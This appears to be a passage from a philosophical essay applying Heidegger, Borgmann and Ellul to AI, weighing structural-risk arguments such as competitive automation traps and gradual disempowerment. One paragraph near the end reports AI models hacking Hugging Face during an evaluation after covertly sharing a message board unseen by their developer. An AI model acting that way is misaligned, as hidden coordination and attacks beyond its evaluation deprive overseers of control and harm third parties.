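His other reason would apply even then. Someone who orders every story to suit their taste never has to deal with a taste unlike their own. Thomson says he is better off reading what great writers have already written, including books that don't appeal to him at first, because they have something to teach him. This is close to Borgmann's view that focal things make claims on people. Thomson still counts exploring and criticising current ideas with ChatGPT, along with looking through a microscope or composing on a synthesizer, among the ways people can have a free relation to technology.

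### Better calculation

Shakeri focuses more on how engineers build the models. He starts from Heidegger's claim that scientists must take nature to be measurable before they can measure it. Engineers make a similar decision when they choose a loss function, the formula that tells a model how wrong it is. His main example is squared error, under which the best prediction is the average of the possible outcomes.

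To adapt Shakeri's example, suppose half the wedding guests want a two-minute speech and half want a ten-minute one. A prediction of six minutes is wrong by four minutes for everyone, so the average squared error is 16. A prediction of two minutes is right for half the guests and wrong by eight minutes for the rest, so the average is 32. Minimising the squared error therefore gives six minutes, a length that no guest wants. Shakeri compares this to what Heidegger called *das Man*, or "the They", the anonymous public whose average opinions people drift into sharing.

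This example does not carry over directly to chatbots. Engineers train language models to assign a probability to each possible continuation, so a model that did this perfectly would give two minutes and ten minutes a probability of one half each. Shakeri objects that in practice this training can make models overconfident. His argument is stronger for the ratings stage, which pushes a model towards answers that raters in general like. He calls the raters the literal voice of the They. That pressure would explain why Anna's speech is pleasant but could be about almost anyone's brother. Researchers could test this by comparing how varied a model's speeches are before and after the ratings stage.

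Shakeri acknowledges that engineers have valuable remedies for many of these faults. They can make a model output an estimate of its uncertainty, or require that its results differ between social groups by no more than a set amount. But he argues that these remedies improve calculation without addressing whether calculation is the right approach. A fairness limit, for example, makes justice a quantity to trade against accuracy.

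This claim could easily become impossible to refute if every improvement counted as more calculation. Shakeri avoids this by naming measures he thinks do resist calculation, such as a right to human review of decisions and a role in the design for the people affected. An outsider can check whether a hospital or court has adopted them.

His claim about care is weaker. "Care" is Heidegger's term for the way things matter to people, who know their time is limited. Shakeri argues that AI has no care, so it can never ask whether it should be pursuing its goal. He gives the example of a medical algorithm that cuts costs, as instructed, by denying treatment to expensive patients. But engineers could train a chatbot to tell Anna that the speech will mean more if she writes it herself. Shakeri could reply that the chatbot would still not care about her, and he may be right. Even so, the lack of care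 would not explain why some systems raise the question and others don't. He says he is not offering a rival to causal explanations. He also admits that bureaucracies pursue bad targets too, though the people in them can at least feel uneasy.

Shakeri concludes that people should treat AI as equipment, like a hammer that a carpenter stops noticing while using it. He thinks this dissolves the "alignment problem", the problem of getting AI to pursue what people want, and leaves engineers with an instrument to calibrate. But whoever calibrates it still has to find out whether it does what its users want, which is much of the original problem. Borgmann also gives a reason to be wary of equipment that people stop noticing. The carpenter can forget the hammer because of a skill, while a family can forget its furnace because it is behind a wall, and a chatbot that gives Anna a finished speech is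 much more like the furnace.

### The runner and the simulator

Anna may care less about the speech than about the warm feeling in the room when she sits down. If so, Borgmann's warning about devices that sell people a sensation applies to her. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life*, he contrasted a runner, whose effort and motion are one, with a driver, whose effort was the earlier work that paid for the car.

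Borgmann took up simulation in *Crossing the Postmodern Divide* (1992), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a criticism of a consumer culture that increasingly prefers the artificial to the real. He imagines a jogger on a treadmill with moving pictures of a landscape, and then improves the simulator until the run feels the same as one in the mountains. The remaining difference, he argues, is how the run connects to the rest of the runner's life. A run in the mountains takes her through the country where she lives, and she may meet a storm or a bear that she did not ask for. The simulated run can start and stop at the press of a button only because it is cut off from its surroundings. Borgmann calls such experiences hyperreal. They are brilliant, rich and pliable, and he thinks that something so pliable can make no claim on anyone.

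The argument shows that the two runs are different even if they feel the same. Whether the difference matters depends on what the runner wants. Someone who can no longer walk in the mountains might be very glad of the simulator, and Borgmann could only point out that it is not a mountain.

### Company on demand

Borgmann uses similar reasoning to argue that people who meet through a network become disposable to one another, since someone who can be dismissed at will can make no claim on anyone either. Feenberg's ALS patients were an exception, but they were talking to other people. Someone using an AI companion, a chatbot that a company sells as a friend or lover, may not be talking to anyone.

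The *Typology* adds a third kind of relation to Borgmann's account for such cases. In an instrument-relation, as between a pianist and a piano, people extend their powers through skill. In a device-relation, they consume what hidden machinery provides. In a companion-relation, the commodity is human presence, which a person can now have without social skill, courtesy or the risk of embarrassment. The essay gives language a special role because a polite reply makes it hard to resist the feeling that someone has sent a message, while a generated picture does not produce that feeling. Users of ELIZA, a simple conversation program from 1966, already had this feeling.

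In some of the essay's cases, AI stands in for the user, such as by writing an apology or replying in the user's voice after being trained to do so. Anna's speech is a milder case because she is in the room, but the guests take the words as hers.

AI companions do not fit the device paradigm as neatly as a furnace does. A furnace gives the same heat as a fire, but the essay denies that AI gives the same presence as a person. If that is right, a companion simulates company without providing it, and Borgmann's jogger is a better comparison than his furnace. But a lonely person who only wants to *feel* less alone may get exactly that, and then the feeling has become the commodity, as Borgmann feared. The judgement that nobody is there also needs support from outside his theory. The essay acknowledges that it has not argued for this judgement, and relies on the theologian Noreen Herzfeld and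 the philosopher Martin Buber.

"Disposable" also only partly describes AI companions. In February 2023, the makers of Replika, a popular companion app, removed its erotic role-play, and many users said they were grieving. A user can delete a companion at any time, and the company can change it overnight, but these users clearly did not find theirs easy to replace. Borgmann's theory explains their dependence on hidden machinery better than their attachment, since he thought that things people can switch off have little hold on them.

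### What the theories add

A critic with no theory of technology could object that Anna's speech contains errors, sounds generic, uses electricity and exposes her family's private life. An accurate, original speech from a private system running on clean power should satisfy this critic. It would worry Borgmann more, because it would give people even less reason to write their own.

Borgmann's theory implies that as chatbots improve, fewer people preparing wedding speeches will ring an old flatmate to talk about the couple. Researchers could test this by asking a few hundred people preparing such speeches, half of them with a chatbot, how many conversations they had about the couple. A sociologist who had never read Borgmann could also predict the result, but might not think to count the conversations, since they are not part of the speech.

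Thomson's argument implies that people's standards will change. After months of reading AI prose, they should be more content with it and perhaps less patient with a clumsy but sincere speech. Comparing heavy and light chatbot users would not be enough to test this, because people who already liked smooth prose may use chatbots more. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to read either AI or human prose, then ask them to judge the same speeches. If the two groups judged the speeches alike, that would count against Thomson's argument.

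The *Typology* makes a more hopeful prediction. When machines took over heavy labour, people got out of shape and then took up gyms and marathons. The essay predicts that AI will likewise leave people intellectually unfit within a generation or two, and that they will need to practise thinking and writing deliberately. But running became popular partly because people could see and feel what they had lost, and people whose reasoning has weakened may find the loss harder to notice.

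These predictions depend on the idea that means can change ends, which Heidegger, Borgmann and Feenberg share, and not on Heidegger's more ambitious history of Being.

### Where AI fits badly

If Anna had written the speech herself and only asked the chatbot which parts dragged, she would have done the work, like the students whose AI tutor gave hints and withheld answers. The *Typology* allows for this because it classifies relations, not technologies, so a chatbot can be a device for one person and an instrument for another. The claim that AI is a device is then a claim about how people use it. The essay's answer is that a technology can still invite one use more than another. A parent and child could invent a story together with a chatbot, but according to the essay, the chatbot invites them to order one. This may be true of most chatbots now, though a designer could change it.

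A harder case is someone who spends a whole evening writing the speech with the chatbot, adding memories and rejecting drafts. Borgmann thought that hidden machinery and relief from effort "go hand in hand". The chatbot's machinery is about as hidden as it could be, yet this person is working hard and thinking about the couple. The *Typology* runs into the same problem with racing drivers, who are highly skilled but may not know how their cars work. If people can be engaged without understanding the machinery, Borgmann has less reason to object to its being hidden.

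Some chatbots also show their reasoning steps before they answer, which seems to bring the machinery back into view. If the steps include a joke about her brother's cooking that the answer leaves out, Anna can tell the chatbot to put it back. She can act on what she reads, whereas Borgmann argued that people who understood a microchip could still do nothing to it with their hands. However, the reasoning she reads is also text from the same model, and it may leave out things that affected the answer.

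Researchers can also look inside the network, but Shakeri says this only makes the calculation more transparent. On his Heideggerian view, Anna's ability to inspect the reasoning makes no difference to enframing. On Borgmann's view, it could make the chatbot somewhat less of a device, provided she used what she saw. So Borgmann, unlike Heidegger, offers some guidance to a company deciding whether to show its users the reasoning.

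## Do the theories support the claim that AI poses structural risks?

Anna's wedding speech does little harm to anybody. But suppose her employer expects her to produce all her letters and reports with a chatbot because its competitors do. Anna can't simply decide to write them herself again, and her employer may not be able to afford to let her. Researchers who study structural risk have this kind of pressure in mind. They came to it mainly through political science, so their claims may resemble Heidegger's and Borgmann's without gaining any support from them.

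### Railways and avalanches

The term "structural risk" goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the policy website Lawfare. At the time, most discussions divided AI risk into misuse, such as faking a video of a politician, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division kept attention on the last step before the harm, where a person misuses a system or the system fails. They wanted analysts to also ask how a technology changes the situation in which people choose and the incentives they face.

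Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the outbreak of the First World War as an example. Interlocking railway timetables meant that European governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to push governments that mostly thought they were defending themselves into the war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. But if the interpretation is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though they worked as their builders intended and nobody misused them.

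We can recognise a structural risk by imagining that one person had behaved differently. Many accidents and crimes would not have happened if an engineer had been more careful or a user more honest. When a risk is structural, the danger would stay about the same, because somebody else in the same position would probably have done the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

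AI can change the conditions people act under in ways that make harm more likely. If it helped one state find another's hidden missile submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to strike back, and might fire first in a crisis. The fighting need not involve any AI. Existing pressures can also affect how people build AI. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian whom it had detected in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

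### What counts as structural

A more cautious team might have left the automatic braking on, so the Uber crash was partly an accident in the ordinary sense. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) treat structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than a separate category of risk. On this view, we can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular danger, but not what share of AI risk is structural. Still, some dangers need neither malice nor incompetence. In one of their examples, capable, well-meaning people gradually hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind their competitors.

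Kilian (2024, revised 2025) counts much more as structural risk in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*. He sorts structural risks by what comes first in the chain of causes. If rivalry between companies leads one of them to release an untested model, the rivalry is an "antecedent structural cause". If social media algorithms change what people believe and how they vote, the algorithms are an "antecedent AI system cause". His third category, "deleterious feedback loops", covers cases such as distrust over autonomous weapons, which may lead rival states to build more of them and deepen the distrust.

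Kilian admits that which cause came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. His categories are also very broad, since one of his examples is using AI to design a bioweapon, which most people would call misuse. If nearly every AI risk counts as structural, the claim that AI poses structural risks is easy to support but tells us very little.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, defines structural risk more narrowly. It limits the term to harm that comes from several people, organisations or AI systems acting on one another, and that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's aims or one system's safety controls. The cause must also build up slowly enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. Dafoe is a co-author, and the definition still reflects the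 avalanche comparison.

Some of Shah and colleagues' examples of structural risk could have come from Borgmann. AI entertainment and companions may distract people from "more genuine pursuits and relationships", and people may lose their sense of achievement as AI does more of their work. Other examples are political. AI systems may gradually take over economic and political responsibilities, or everyone may come to rely on the same assistant for morally important decisions, which could fix its values in place. Shah and colleagues note that some of these examples may not count as severe harm. They leave all of them out of their safety plan because, they argue, structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily provide.

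AI companions fit the definition of structural risk badly. Someone who spends his evenings talking to a chatbot could reduce the harm to himself by stopping, whatever anyone else did. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists such cases under human-computer interaction, as a loss of the ability to shape a fulfilling life, and lists races between AI developers under socioeconomic harm. Borgmann wrote far more about fulfilling lives than about such races.

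### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the most developed structural argument about AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power. In their account, these institutions serve people, though far from perfectly, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They think it may matter more that the institutions have always needed human work and thought to function.

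The economy can serve people without anyone intending it to, because people are both its workers and its customers. A customer in a rich country can buy coffee almost anywhere because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn their living by supplying it, and she can pay because she earns money too. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of that output. States have also needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even fairly ruthless rulers a reason to educate them.

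Suppose AI does more and more of this work, better and more cheaply. Wages become a smaller part of the economy, so people have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what people want. Strikes become less effective. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to listen to its citizens. Where a market already rewards something harmful, such as addictive content, AI supplies it more effectively than people did. Companies that grow rich by automating can use their money to influence the politicians and the public who might have restrained them, so each loss of human influence makes the others harder to reverse.

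Kulveit and his colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, thanks to government payments or shares in companies, but they have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and power, and humanity might die out.

Each step is plausible, but the argument needs nearly all of them to hold. AI has to replace people in almost all kinds of work, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks. Governments have to fail to share the gains, or share them in a way that leaves people with no say. Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison for the claim about states. Governments in the Persian Gulf get most of their revenue from oil and give their citizens little power, as we would expect if the argument were right. Norway also has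 a lot of oil, but its democracy was well established before it discovered oil and has survived. So a state's need for its people's work may matter less once it has strong institutions, though nobody knows whether Norway's would survive if the state no longer needed its people for anything.

### What the arguments share

All these writers hold that a technology can cause harm without a bad user or a fault. Borgmann's furnace worked perfectly, but families who installed it stopped spending their evenings together, which none of them had intended. Heidegger's power station supplies electricity as its engineers planned. Feenberg makes the same point about guns by comparing armed and unarmed countries.

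Borgmann also agrees with Zwetsloot and Dafoe that judging tools one at a time is not enough, but he considers the combined effect of the devices in a person's life, while they consider how the choices of many people affect one another. His approach has a practical consequence for AI that theirs does not, which is that testing products separately can miss what they do together. A chatbot that drafts emails, one that explains homework and one that offers company could each pass every safety test, but together they might take away most of the occasions on which a teenager would otherwise have asked another person for help.

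Kilian comes closest to Heidegger when he warns that AI could narrow the range of choices people consider. If a system bases its advice on past decisions, and people mostly follow the advice, their new decisions will look more and more like the old ones. But Kilian is worried about people having fewer options, while Heidegger feared that ordering would drive out every other way things can show up. An AI system that offered a hotel owner a thousand original ways to make money from a forest would address Kilian's worry but not Heidegger's, because the owner could still see the forest only as a resource.

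Another similarity is that each step can be reasonable while the result is unwelcome. Watching television tonight is a sensible choice, and so is saving money by automating an office. However, a family that switches off its television gets most of its evening back whatever the neighbours do. Borgmann thought that moving the set out of the living room would help because the family watches mainly out of habit. A firm deciding whether to automate, by contrast, has to worry about its rivals.

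### Two firms

Suppose two insurance firms compete for the same customers, and each has to decide whether to keep its claims staff or hand their work to AI. The invented figures below are yearly profits in millions.

| | The rival keeps its staff | The rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm keeps its staff** | Firm 10, rival 10 | Firm 4, rival 14 |
| **The firm automates** | Firm 14, rival 4 | Firm 7, rival 7 |

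If only one of two competing firms automates, its costs fall and it can take customers from the other. If both automate, neither has an advantage, and competition forces them to pass most of the savings on to customers.

For each manager, automating brings in 14 instead of 10 if the rival keeps its staff, and 7 instead of 4 if the rival automates. Automating is therefore better whatever the rival does, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant strategy. Both firms automate and make 7 each, although each would have made 10 if neither had. This happens even though nobody is malicious or stupid and the software works. Replacing one manager with a kinder one who keeps the staff would not help much, because that firm would make 4 and the rival would still automate.

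Now suppose the government charges 5 million a year to any firm that automates. A firm that automates alone makes 9 million instead of 14, and if both automate they make 2 million each. Each firm now does better by keeping its staff, whatever its rival does. It makes 10 million rather than 9 if the rival keeps its staff, and 4 million rather than 2 if the rival automates. Both firms therefore keep their staff and make 10 million each, and neither pays the charge. Any charge above 4 million would have the same effect, because a firm can gain at most 4 million by automating.

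But the charge has to apply to both firms. If only one faced it, that firm would keep its staff and make 4 while its rival automated and made 14. This is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe look for shared norms and institutions instead of relying on the conscience of individual companies or countries. They point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which states agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as evidence that even rivals can sometimes agree on shared rules.

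The game shows only that firms could reach this result without wanting to, not that the result is bad for society. Lower profits for insurers are not in themselves a harm to society, and competition authorities exist partly to stop firms from protecting their profits by agreement. The table leaves out the customers, who may be paying less, and the claims staff, who have lost their jobs. To judge the result, we would need to know whether the staff find other work and whether anyone is left who can tell when the software treats a widow unfairly. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect harm of this sort.

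### Does the trap need enframing?

The trap depends on the size of the profits and on the firms' inability to hold each other to an agreement. Two managers who knew Heidegger's work well would face the same incentives, and a theory of how things appear to people doesn't help analyze the trap.

A Heideggerian can reply that the problem starts with the payoff table. It includes only profit, so the people who have handled claims for twenty years appear in it only as a cost. Anyone who accepts the table as a description of the managers' situation has already accepted that staff are a resource to keep or replace according to yield. On this view, enframing makes the game look like a complete description of that situation.

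A simple calculation gives this reply some support. Suppose each manager thinks that keeping the staff is worth 5 million in its own right. If the rival keeps its staff, doing the same is then worth 15 million, and automating is worth 14 million. If the rival automates, keeping the staff is worth 9 million, and automating is worth 7 million. Both firms therefore keep their staff without any charge, so a change in what managers care about can have the same effect as a law.

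But a firm needs money to pay its rent, whatever else its manager cares about. If the rival automates, she may value her position at 9, but the firm has made only 4. If it needs 5 to stay open, it closes, and the firm that counted only profit takes its customers. So competition can leave an industry full of firms that behave as if only profit mattered, even if few people in it believe that. Kulveit and his colleagues predict the same for whole societies, where those who resist the pressure to replace people eventually lose out to those who give in.

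Sturt, the wheelwright, fits this explanation better than Heidegger's. He thought of his men as friends, but he still had to bring in the machines. His view of his work seems to have changed after the shop did, if it changed at all.

The Heideggerian does better to ask where the figures come from. The lone automator makes 14 only because customers are willing to deal with software. If they insisted on talking to a person, that firm might make 8 and its rival 12, and neither would have a reason to automate. Thomson expects people to lower their standards to what machines offer, and Borgmann thought that they lose interest in what lies behind a commodity. If they are right, customers who deal with software for a few years will mind it less, and the lone automator's profit will rise from 8 towards 14. Game theorists usually take people's preferences as given, whereas these theories are about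 how devices change them. The theories can't explain why the trap holds once the figures are in place, but they may explain how the figures arose. The figures could also have changed because the software got better.

### Being useful

Structural risk researchers mostly worry about the loss of power and, in the worst case, of life. Heidegger and Borgmann worried about the loss of meaning. People can lose either power or meaning without losing the other. Suppose AI does all the work and makes all the important decisions in a town, and the residents receive a comfortable income and spend their days cooking together, fishing and playing in the town band. Kulveit and his colleagues would regard these people as disempowered. Borgmann would admire much about their lives, although he also valued civic life and would want them to have more say in running the town. He would be more concerned than Kulveit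 and his colleagues about a well-run democracy where everyone goes home and watches television alone. Evidence of one kind of loss is therefore not necessarily evidence of the other.

Heidegger's view conflicts outright with that of Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people have been fairly safe because the economy and the state depend on them. Heidegger objected to regarding people this way, as "human resources" kept available because they are useful to a system. He feared that people were turning into standing reserve, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will make people unnecessary.

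Both fears could be justified. Usefulness is a poor reason to value people, but it has given workers the power to strike and citizens the power to refuse their taxes. If Heidegger is right that people now see one another mainly as resources, then those who stop being useful have little left to protect them. Neither Heidegger nor Kulveit makes this combined argument, but it is probably the best use a structural risk researcher could make of enframing. The argument would need evidence that people do see one another that way, but most countries spend a great deal on pensioners who no longer work.

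The theories also expose a weakness in how Kulveit and his colleagues measure harm. They call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. But AI companions and AI-written stories may change what people want, just as quick meals might teach a family to think of dinner as refuelling. A culture could then satisfy everybody while people had less and less influence over it, and a measure of satisfaction would not detect the loss. Kulveit and his colleagues partly recognise this problem, saying in a note that culture shapes preferences and that we can still compare how different cultures affect human welfare. That comparison requires an idea of welfare that goes beyond getting what one wants. Borgmann has one, but his critics call it paternalistic.

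### Is managing risk part of the problem?

Kim Hecker's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), examines whether people who study existential risk can learn from Heidegger. Their field grew up around the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in the early 2000s. They study threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as engineered diseases, nuclear war and advanced AI. They think technology could destroy us, but also that without more of it something else, such as an asteroid, eventually will.

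Hecker first objects that researchers in the field put technology at the centre of human history without ever asking what technology is. They often call dangerous inventions "dual-use", meaning people can use them for good or ill. Hecker points out that, on the instrumental view, this is true of every tool, so the label adds nothing. If technology is a neutral tool, all its bad results must come from lack of skill or malicious intent.

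Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their article three months after Hecker submitted the thesis. They objected to almost the same view, that AI risks come either from a lack of skill, which leads to accidents, or from malicious intent, which leads to misuse. Hecker used Heidegger to find the gap in this view that the idea of structural risk then filled. This is the clearest case of a substantive theory helping someone see what the usual discussion of AI risk left out, but it doesn't show how large the omitted danger is.

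Hecker's other complaint, that all risk management is "technological behaviour" in Heidegger's terms, also applies to people who study structural risk. In the 1950s, Heidegger noticed that scientists were asking how to tame atomic energy before it got out of control and destroyed everything. He thought the question was natural but that it strengthened the will to master things, which was the deeper trouble. Hecker argues that existential risk researchers ask the same question about more technologies. They want safe designs for each machine, and also control over the order in which inventions arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. They treat humanity's future as a technical problem to optimise.

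Hecker illustrates this attitude with a passage from the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch writes that people once froze to death on top of the wood that could have saved them, because they did not know how to make fire. He concludes that we should not make much of the distinction between natural disasters and disasters that come from ignorance. For Hecker, this is Heidegger's world in which people look at nature and meet only themselves. But Hecker concedes that the wish behind it is mostly an ordinary wish to stay alive, not a dream of perfecting the world.

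An arms treaty would be technological behaviour too, and so would the charge on automation, since an official would adjust it until firms behaved as the government wanted. But if every measure against a danger is a form of ordering, the objection applies equally to good and bad measures and can't help anyone choose between them. Some measures also involve doing less. States that signed the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop making certain chemicals, which seems closer to Heidegger's idea of letting a device go than to extending mastery.

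The objection has more force against particular remedies. Suppose a government accepted that people are safe only while institutions need them, and passed a law requiring a human in every office to preserve that need. Those employees would serve as a safety component. They might sign off on decisions they had no time to understand, and would probably know it. Heidegger describes well what is wrong with such a job, and a risk manager who only counted employees would miss it.

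Hecker doesn't side with Heidegger, because Heidegger offers no reason to act even against nuclear war. The thesis considers several explanations. Heidegger may have thought a fully technical world worse than a destroyed one, given up on politics after his support for the Nazis, or believed that planning against catastrophe was itself technological thinking. He wrote that reckoning with reality in terms of decline and loss was "merely technological behavior", a criticism that would also apply to Kulveit's paper and most of Borgmann's work. Hecker turns instead to Heidegger's former students Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders, who shared much of his criticism of technology but thought the bomb had made political action urgent. Anders complained that Heidegger worried about Being when the real task was to save human beings.

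### Analogy, explanation and evidence

The two theories add most to the structural claims about daily life, such as distraction by AI companions and the loss of a sense of achievement. Borgmann explains why these claims might be true. If company is available on demand, people have less reason to go to the trouble of finding it elsewhere, and if a machine does the work, finishing it is no longer much of an achievement. Researchers have also found some evidence of the kind of change he predicted, such as junior developers asking their colleagues fewer questions, though the evidence comes from their research and his theory only suggested what to look for.

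Borgmann also gives some support to one step in the argument for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and his colleagues expect people to stop learning skills that they think AI will take over, which would make it harder to do without AI later. The experiments on mathematics and programming are consistent with this, but they don't show that a whole profession would be unable to go back to working without AI.

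Borgmann provides only an analogy for the competitive trap. His television viewers and the two insurers both reach a bad result through sensible steps, and the comparison may help a reader who finds that idea strange. But the insurers' trap does not depend on his theory, and his remedies, which start at home, would not get them out of it.

The theories don't support the claims about war, political power or extinction. Heidegger's account applies in the same way to software that tracks submarines and software that tracks rainfall, so it can't explain why the first would make nuclear war more likely. Neither he nor Borgmann gives a reason to think a state would stop listening to citizens whose taxes it didn't need, and oil states are much better evidence on that question.

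Enframing seems to fit all of these cases well, but it would fit the railways whether or not their timetables contributed to the outbreak of the First World War, so it is not evidence that the timetables mattered. If historians decided that the timetables had played no part, Zwetsloot and Dafoe would lose their main historical example, but Heidegger's account would be unaffected.

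## Do they make claims of structural AI risk untestable or fatalistic?

The concept of enframing would fit the railway timetables of 1914 whether or not they helped cause the war, and Heidegger told his audience in 1955 that nobody could stop the atomic age. Someone who explains AI with his theory could easily repeat both faults, describing a danger in terms that no event could contradict and treating it as unavoidable. The two faults are separate, because a fatalistic claim can be easy to test, such as an astronomer's claim that an asteroid will hit the Earth next Tuesday whatever anyone does.

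### Claims that could turn out false

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that we can't prove or disprove stories about a future AI escaping human control, only judge how plausible they are. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst conceivable outcome and more to how societies are building AI into their institutions now, since any such future would have to develop from present conditions.

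This advice favours structural claims. On Shah and colleagues' definition, structural harm builds up slowly, so researchers should have time to measure it. But people can also word a structural claim so that no measurement could count against it. The table lists three common claims worded this way, with a measure, a comparison and a result that would make each one testable.

| Claim | A version no observation could contradict | Measure | Comparison | Result that would count against it |
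|---|---|---|---|---|
| People become dependent on AI | People already depend on AI, and those who feel independent have not noticed | How well people do their usual work without AI | Staff who have used AI for a year and staff who have not, assigned at random, tested a month after the AI users give it up | Both groups do equally well |
| Institutions stop needing people | Institutions already serve only the system, and what they still do for people keeps them quiet | How often laws follow majority opinion in polls | Countries where AI has sharply cut the share of tax that comes from wages, and similar countries where it has not | Governments in both groups follow majority opinion as often as before |
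| Competition prevents restraint | Nobody can slow AI down, and a company that seems to do so is preparing to go faster | How often, and for how long, companies delay models for safety reasons | Companies with a rival close behind, and companies with a comfortable lead | Companies delay just as often and as long with a rival close behind |

The test of dependence includes a month's wait to distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a temporary one. Suppose that on the day they give up AI, the insurance staff who used it judge 60% of claims correctly, while those who did not use it judge 75% correctly. If the first group is back to 74% a month later, its loss was temporary, though it would still matter during a breakdown. The Norwegian colonoscopy study came close to this design, though without random assignment, and found no lasting loss.

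Gradual disempowerment is harder to test because it joins two claims, that AI makes governments need their citizens less and that governments then stop listening to them. A country could go through the first change without the second, as Norway arguably did with oil. Researchers also have few countries to compare, and the evidence might arrive only after citizens' loss of influence had become hard to reverse. A government could reasonably act before then, as people insure their houses without waiting for a fire. But it should say what evidence would lead it to drop the policy.

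The versions of structural AI risk claims that no observation could contradict resemble Heidegger's account of enframing, which covers even the people who oppose it. Borgmann's theory is more useful for the testable versions, because he tells researchers which activities to count. Neither philosopher's work forces a researcher to choose a testable or an untestable version. The claim about competition, for instance, comes from game theory, and people can make it impossible to refute without having read Heidegger.

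### "Mostly theoretical"

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides some evidence of how far the process has gone. AI agents are systems that act through software tools, for example by editing files or sending emails. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 publicly available tools made for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. He separated tools that only read or analyse information from "action" tools, which change something. Action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use over that period.

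Stein writes that the structural risks of agents, such as many financial agents withdrawing money at once and causing a bank run, or agents flooding emergency lines meant for human callers, "are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised". The remark comes from his background discussion, not his results. He counted tools and estimated their use from downloads, without seeing whether anyone ran them, and he did not look for harms.

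His data are relevant to the claim about institutions, though. Software development accounted for 90 per cent of the downloads, so if institutions in general had already stopped needing people by early 2026, agents using these tools were probably not the reason. Stein suggests watching how widely action tools spread across different kinds of work to see whether agents are taking on the range of tasks that people do. That would be a useful early measure for the second row of the table.

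His data end before July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. The blogger thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the models had been sharing what amounted to a message board for months, and that OpenAI detected this only after the attack. This was a loss of control, so it is not a counterexample to Stein's remark about structural harm. It would be partly structural if competition had led OpenAI to supervise its models less carefully, as it seems to have influenced Uber's engineers.

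### Ellul's autonomous technique

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French writer whom Feenberg names beside Heidegger as a typical substantive theorist, makes the strongest version of the claim that nobody can stop technological development. His main book on the subject appeared in 1954, the same year Heidegger published his lecture on technology. Ellul uses "technique" to mean any regular method for reaching an end, including filing systems and training courses as well as machines.

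Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, explains how Ellul thought technique had changed. People in earlier societies used a few local methods, seldom tried to perfect them, and fitted them into a way of life that had other purposes. Modern technique is the whole body of methods that people have worked out rationally for the greatest efficiency in every field. Ellul gives it six main traits:

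- **Automatism.** Once experts have calculated the most efficient method, there is nothing left to decide.
- **Self-augmentation.** Each technique creates problems that only further techniques can solve.
- **Unity.** Techniques form a whole, so people cannot keep the good ones and drop the bad.
- **Linkage.** Each technique requires others. Factories needed new ways of selling goods, and their workers needed planned cities and mass entertainment.
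- **Universality.** Technique spreads to every country and every part of life.
- **Autonomy.** Technique follows its own needs and accepts no outside judgement, including a moral one.

Self-augmentation is the most persuasive of these when applied to AI. Heystee suggests that engineers developed image recognition and language processing because earlier technology had produced more data than people could handle, and that these systems will create further problems. Stein's data contain a more literal example. In January 2025, developers had AI help with 6 per cent of the new servers that supply tools to agents. In February 2026, the share was 62 per cent.

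In a later book, Ellul wrote that technology "ultimately depends only on itself". Heystee says he did not mean that technique is literally a living thing, since it exists only in what people and machines do. Ellul is also less mysterious than Heidegger about where technique came from. He thought that five conditions, including a growing population and a suitable economy, happened to coincide in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

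Ellul's account begins with a coincidence, so it can be tested against historical evidence, and some of that evidence counts against it. *Technique and Control*, a book about his work, points out that he plays down the role of governments and businesses in driving innovation. The American military paid for one of the first electronic computers to calculate the paths of artillery shells, and later paid for the network that grew into the Internet. If funders decide which problems engineers work on, they could fund work on other problems.

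Ellul's example of unity is atomic energy, where he held that scientists had to develop the bomb before they could build the power station. But Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test, and Canada and Germany later built nuclear power stations without building bombs. Ellul could answer that the Chicago reactor was part of the bomb project and that the other countries used knowledge from it. That shows that the two technologies were connected in the 1940s, but not that they had to be.

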